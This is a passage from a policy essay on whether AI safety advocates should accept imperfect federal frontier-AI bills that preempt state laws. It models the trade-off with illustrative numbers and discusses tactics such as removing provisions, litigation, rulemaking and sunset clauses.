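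Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, grants most of this. But he points out that the same complaints apply to nearly every law, since all laws contain vague terms and all regulators run short of money. In his view, critics should reject an imperfect bill only if they can describe a better one and have some reason to expect that Congress will offer it. He saw no such reason in 2025, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules and he thought the average AI bill was so badly written that whatever came next would probably be worse. He also thought waiting was risky, because language models had gone from useless curiosities to programming at an elite level in about four years.

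Congress still hasn't passed a frontier law, so Salib was right about that. He was too pessimistic about what members would propose, since a serious federal draft appeared within a year.

Salib was writing about people who wanted lighter or federal rules, none of whom had seen their own bill change. Safety groups can borrow his reasoning, but it doesn't clearly support accepting a federal bill that displaces state laws, and he opposed preemption. When he wrote, no state had a law on catastrophic risk, so nothing would be lost by signing the RAISE Act. By June 2026, California and New York had such laws and Illinois was about to get one. The sure gain was now the state laws, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were asking advocates to give up.

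Anton Leicht makes the best argument for that exchange. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written after California enacted SB 53, he urged safety advocates to accept fairly broad preemption in return for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models, because he expected their bargaining position to get worse. As voters notice AI, they worry about jobs and children, and politicians write laws to address those worries. The groups that fought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws could agree because it threatened laws that each of them supported, but a union has much less reason to use its influence to push for biological weapons tests on AI models.

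Leicht also doubted that advocates could slip frontier rules into a popular bill. In the last days of bargaining, legislators cut the clauses that nobody powerful will defend. He expected money to make this worse. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, began with $100 million. He argued that it probably couldn't stop a law protecting children from chatbots, but could easily frighten legislators away from a frontier clause attached to that law.

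His forecast has been only moderately accurate. He wrote that neither "warning shots" nor a popular movement would give frontier safety enough weight, but one such warning, Anthropic's Mythos announcement, helped bring Trahan into negotiations. The evidence on money is thin. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in New York despite some $19 million spent on his behalf, but the winner had been the favorite from the start.

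After safety groups attacked the June draft, Leicht argued that they had also harmed later bills. He asked how many cosponsors the reaction had scared away. He conceded that the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway, so he worried mainly about the next politician who cared about safety, disagreed with the main groups on something else, and had seen the advertisements against Trahan.

This is plausible, but he offers it as a question, and later events point mildly the other way. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors, two from each party. In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a plan from three other members. Safety groups weren't the draft's only opponents either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan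 AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Still, nobody can count the members who decided to avoid the subject.

Charlie Bullock, who opposed the June draft as written, gives another reason to want a federal law soon. He argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to regulate it, and it can't hire and train the people to do so in a few months. Even if the current Commerce Department enforced a statute badly, a later department could build on that work.

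### The case for holding out

Refusing a bill makes sense if the next one will be better, and in 2026 the next one usually was. The FRONTIER Act displaced fewer state laws than the June draft and gave the government an emergency power to suspend models. Companies also changed their positions. In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer endorsed parts of the act, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

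But an advocate who held out because the terms were improving could be right about the terms and still end up with no law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation.

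Preemption makes a bill harder to accept because it blocks future state laws as well as existing ones. Bullock thinks the future ones matter far more. He expects states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and the June draft would have blocked those that regulated how companies develop models. He also worries that a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" federal law could stay in place indefinitely, because state laws have proved much easier to pass than federal ones.

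Whether a weak law prevents stronger regulation later depends on who can still legislate. California's SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, but Illinois required audits the following year. A weak federal law that permanently preempted state laws would leave only Congress able to strengthen the rules, and Congress enacts a small fraction of the bills its members introduce.

### A small model of the choice

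A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *B* be the value of a good law, *b* the value of the drifted bill, and *s* the value of the existing laws that the bill would displace. Let *r* be the chance of reaching the good law after accepting the drifted bill, and *p* the chance of reaching it after refusing. Accepting is better when

*rB* + (1 − *r*)*b* > *pB* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

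Suppose *B* is 10, *b* is 4, *s* is 3 and *r* is 0.1, on a scale where having no law is worth zero. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Refusing is worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 7*p*, so it is better only if *p* is above about 0.23. In general, the break-even value of *p* is (*b* − *s* + *r*(*B* − *b*)) / (*B* − *s*).

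The comparison below changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the starting case | Value of accepting | Refusing is better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 23% |
| There are no existing laws to lose (*s* = 0) | 4.6 | 46% |
| Without the bill, states would pass stronger laws (*s* = 4.5) | 4.6 | 2% |
| The sponsors improve the bill (*b* = 6) | 6.4 | 49% |
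| Refusing also carries a 20% risk of a worse law, worth −2 | 4.6 | 37% |
| Delay halves the value of the good law (*B* = 5) | 4.1 | 55% |
| The drifted bill does harm (*b* = −2) | −0.8 | 0% |

Salib's New York case resembles the row with no existing laws, where refusing made sense only if a critic had almost an even chance of getting something better. Bullock's point about future state laws favors refusal, because a moderate increase in *s* makes refusing reasonable even when the odds of something better are very poor. An advocate who puts *p* at one in three should accept the New York bill, refuse the June draft in the starting case, and accept that draft once the sponsors have improved it. Changing sides in this way need not be inconsistent or in bad faith, though it can look like it.

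The row with a worse law covers Salib's warning about what Congress might produce next. His example was the ten-year moratorium then before Congress.

Even ranking *b* against *s* takes judgment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft defines a "critical safety incident" more broadly than the state laws in some respects and more narrowly in others. The draft's fines could also grow far larger than California's. Someone who cares most about fines would rate the draft well above the state laws, but someone who cares about a type of incident that the draft left out might not.

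### When the bill itself does harm

The model gives a different result for critics who think a law reaches too far, as in the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's dispute with other victims' groups over the Take It Down Act. The act left state laws on intimate images in force, so *s* drops out and only the act's own effects count. Suppose its criminal section is worth 3 and its 48-hour removal rule is worth −5, because of false reports and lost lawful speech, making the act worth −2 overall. Refusing is worth at least zero even if Congress never passes anything better, so with *r* at 0.1 the advocates should refuse at any value of *p*.

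The usual reply is to pass the law now and fix it later. If rejecting it leaves no chance of a good law, then with these numbers, passing it is better only if the chance of a fix is above one in six. The critics also have to count the harm done before any fix.

RAINN and the other groups that supported the act thought the removal rule was worth a lot to victims, so for them *b* was positive. Figures on how many removal requests are false might resolve a disagreement like this, but better forecasts of what Congress will do wouldn't.

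An advocate can also come to think that even the ideal law would do harm, as Paul Berg had about gene-splicing legislation by 1979. *B* is then negative too, and no redrafting can regain the advocate's support.

### When delay is dangerous

If powerful AI arrives soon, a good law that passes in three years may come too late to do much. In the row where delay halves the good law's value, advocates need better than even odds that it will pass to justify refusing the drifted bill. If delay cuts its value to 4, the same as the drifted bill's, refusing is no better even if the good law is certain to pass. This is the strongest form of Salib's argument, and it should trouble advocates who expect dangerous systems within a few years.

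But urgency favors the drifted bill only if that bill takes effect sooner. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the FRONTIER Act's market of private evaluators would take years to set up. If that slow start cut *b* from 4 to 3, and delay also halved the value of the good law, the break-even chance would fall from 55 percent to 10 percent. The argument from urgency therefore depends on what a bill would do in its first year.

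### What the model leaves out

A single advocacy group rarely decides whether a bill passes. If a group's opposition has a 2 percent chance of changing the outcome, its expected effect on the law is 2 percent of the difference in value between accepting the bill and refusing it. If that difference is one point on the scale above, the expected effect is 0.02 points. The opposition could easily have larger effects on the group's allies, its donors and the legislators who might work with it next year.

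This is why Leicht's concession that the June draft was bound to fail matters. If he is right, the choice between *b* and *s* was hardly at stake in June, and the groups should have thought mainly about what other politicians would learn from their response. A defender of the groups could say those politicians learned the right lesson, that preemption provokes opposition.

The model also treats a bill as a final offer, but the June text was an early draft. Obernolte wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that it "isn't a final product". Rejecting a discussion draft is closer to bargaining than to voting no, and opponents lose less by it, provided the sponsors believe that some version would satisfy those opponents.

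### Getting one provision removed

Advocates can do a lot without opposing the whole bill, and asking legislators to remove one provision has the best record. The clearest success came in 2025, when the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* credits opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The bereaved parents of ParentsSOS also got House leaders to rewrite a preemption clause in the children's online safety package.

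CCRI used the same tactic on the Take It Down Act's removal rule and failed, partly because the rule had stronger support. It was the part of the bill that Elliston Berry's family and most victims' groups cared about. By contrast, hardly any senator was willing to defend the moratorium in a recorded vote, and the rest of the budget bill worked without it.

When this tactic works, it is better than any option in the model. If the House had dropped the removal rule, the act in the example above would have gone from −2 to 3, and CCRI wouldn't have had to gamble on a future Congress.

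### Naming a price in advance

Advocates can also publish the minimum they would accept. This gives sponsors a reason to make concessions, because they know what they would get in return. Bullock did this in his article on the June draft, where he wrote that displacing only those state laws that the federal law replaced would be a very reasonable compromise. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause came close to that. There is no documentary evidence that the sponsors were following his advice, and other critics also wanted narrower preemption, but the outcome is at least encouraging.

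In September, 20 organizations published their own minimum demands, including a federal floor that would not preempt any state laws. A sponsor who had just narrowed preemption to satisfy critics might reasonably have wondered what the concession had achieved. Several of the signatories had praised the July bill without endorsing it, and the summer's incidents gave them grounds to ask for more. But stated demands are only useful if they stay the same for a while, and a large coalition tends to settle on terms that its most reluctant member can accept.

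Leicht advises safety groups against publicly announcing that they would trade preemption. He thinks a group that does so will lose allies even if the deal falls through, and that the other side will take the announcement as weakness. He would have less committed organizations signal openness while researchers exchange proposals, and the larger groups would then voice mild reservations and quietly let the bill pass. That might produce a deal faster, but child safety groups and unions would learn about the trade only after their allies had made it, which is a good reason for them to be suspicious now.

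### Going to court

Advocates who think a law is too broad can sue to have part of it removed, but a lawsuit does almost nothing for those who think it too weak, because it can't add a missing duty. Ian Russell, for example, couldn't have sued to put a general duty of care into Britain's Online Safety Act.

The chance that a court will strike down part of an overbroad law changes the value of accepting it. In the Take It Down example, a 50 percent chance that courts would strike down the removal rule and leave the criminal section would raise the act's value from −2 to about 0.5. The act would break even at a 40 percent chance. Mary Anne Franks hoped for an outcome like this, but the removal rule took effect on schedule.

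The advocates' own lawsuits have not done well. CDT and EFF each challenged the FCC over the 1994 wiretap law, and both lost.

Suits over preemption would probably be hard to win as well. Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and struck it down. If a federal act preempted a state's audit law, the state couldn't safely bring it back as a condition for selling AI products.

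### Shaping the agency's rules

Agencies often settle questions that legislatures leave open. The FTC's decision to apply the Take It Down Act's removal rule to deepfakes resolved one of Franks's main objections without a change to the statute, though there is no sign that she persuaded the commission. In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom's first codes disappointed the Molly Rose Foundation.

The FRONTIER Act would leave a lot to agency rules. According to Lori Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules. They would cover the minimum contents of a company's safety framework, the licensing of evaluators, and how much a company can change a model or framework before new duties apply. The official would use notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes public comments before finishing it.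 Safety groups have the technical staff to write good comments, and few other groups in their coalition would make the effort.

Industry will also comment on proposed rules, and it has more lawyers than the advocates do. According to the summary, the Under Secretary could also raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that bring a company under the act, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The official could therefore release companies from the rules but apparently couldn't add any, even if a small developer learned to build a dangerous model cheaply. Bullock adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and that courts have become wary of agencies that read their powers broadly. Advocates who accept a weak bill hoping to strengthen it through rulemaking need a sympathetic agency and a statute that clearly lets it act.

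### Setting an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It limits the damage from a bad provision and forces legislators to return to the subject, so it raises *r* in the model.

The June draft had such a clause, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal duties on frontier developers would also have expired after three years. Suppose the deadline raised the chance of a good law from 0.1 to 0.3, and the state laws came back into force if Congress did nothing. Accepting would then be worth at least 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, and refusing would be better only if it gave more than a 30 percent chance of a good law, instead of 23 percent. A sunset clause therefore makes a drifted bill somewhat easier to accept, but by less than its supporters may hope, because the federal duties expire along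 with the preemption.

Advocates can lose a restriction because the law sets an expiry date, as happened with two American gun laws. The Brady Act's waiting period ended after five years, as its text required. The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. Without these time limits, both restrictions would have stayed in force until opponents found the votes to repeal them.

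Safety advocates would want only the preemption to expire, with the duties on companies left in place. The companies would then be the ones under pressure to return to Congress, since they would lose their single national standard if nothing passed. They would therefore resist this more than a clause that ended the preemption and the duties together.
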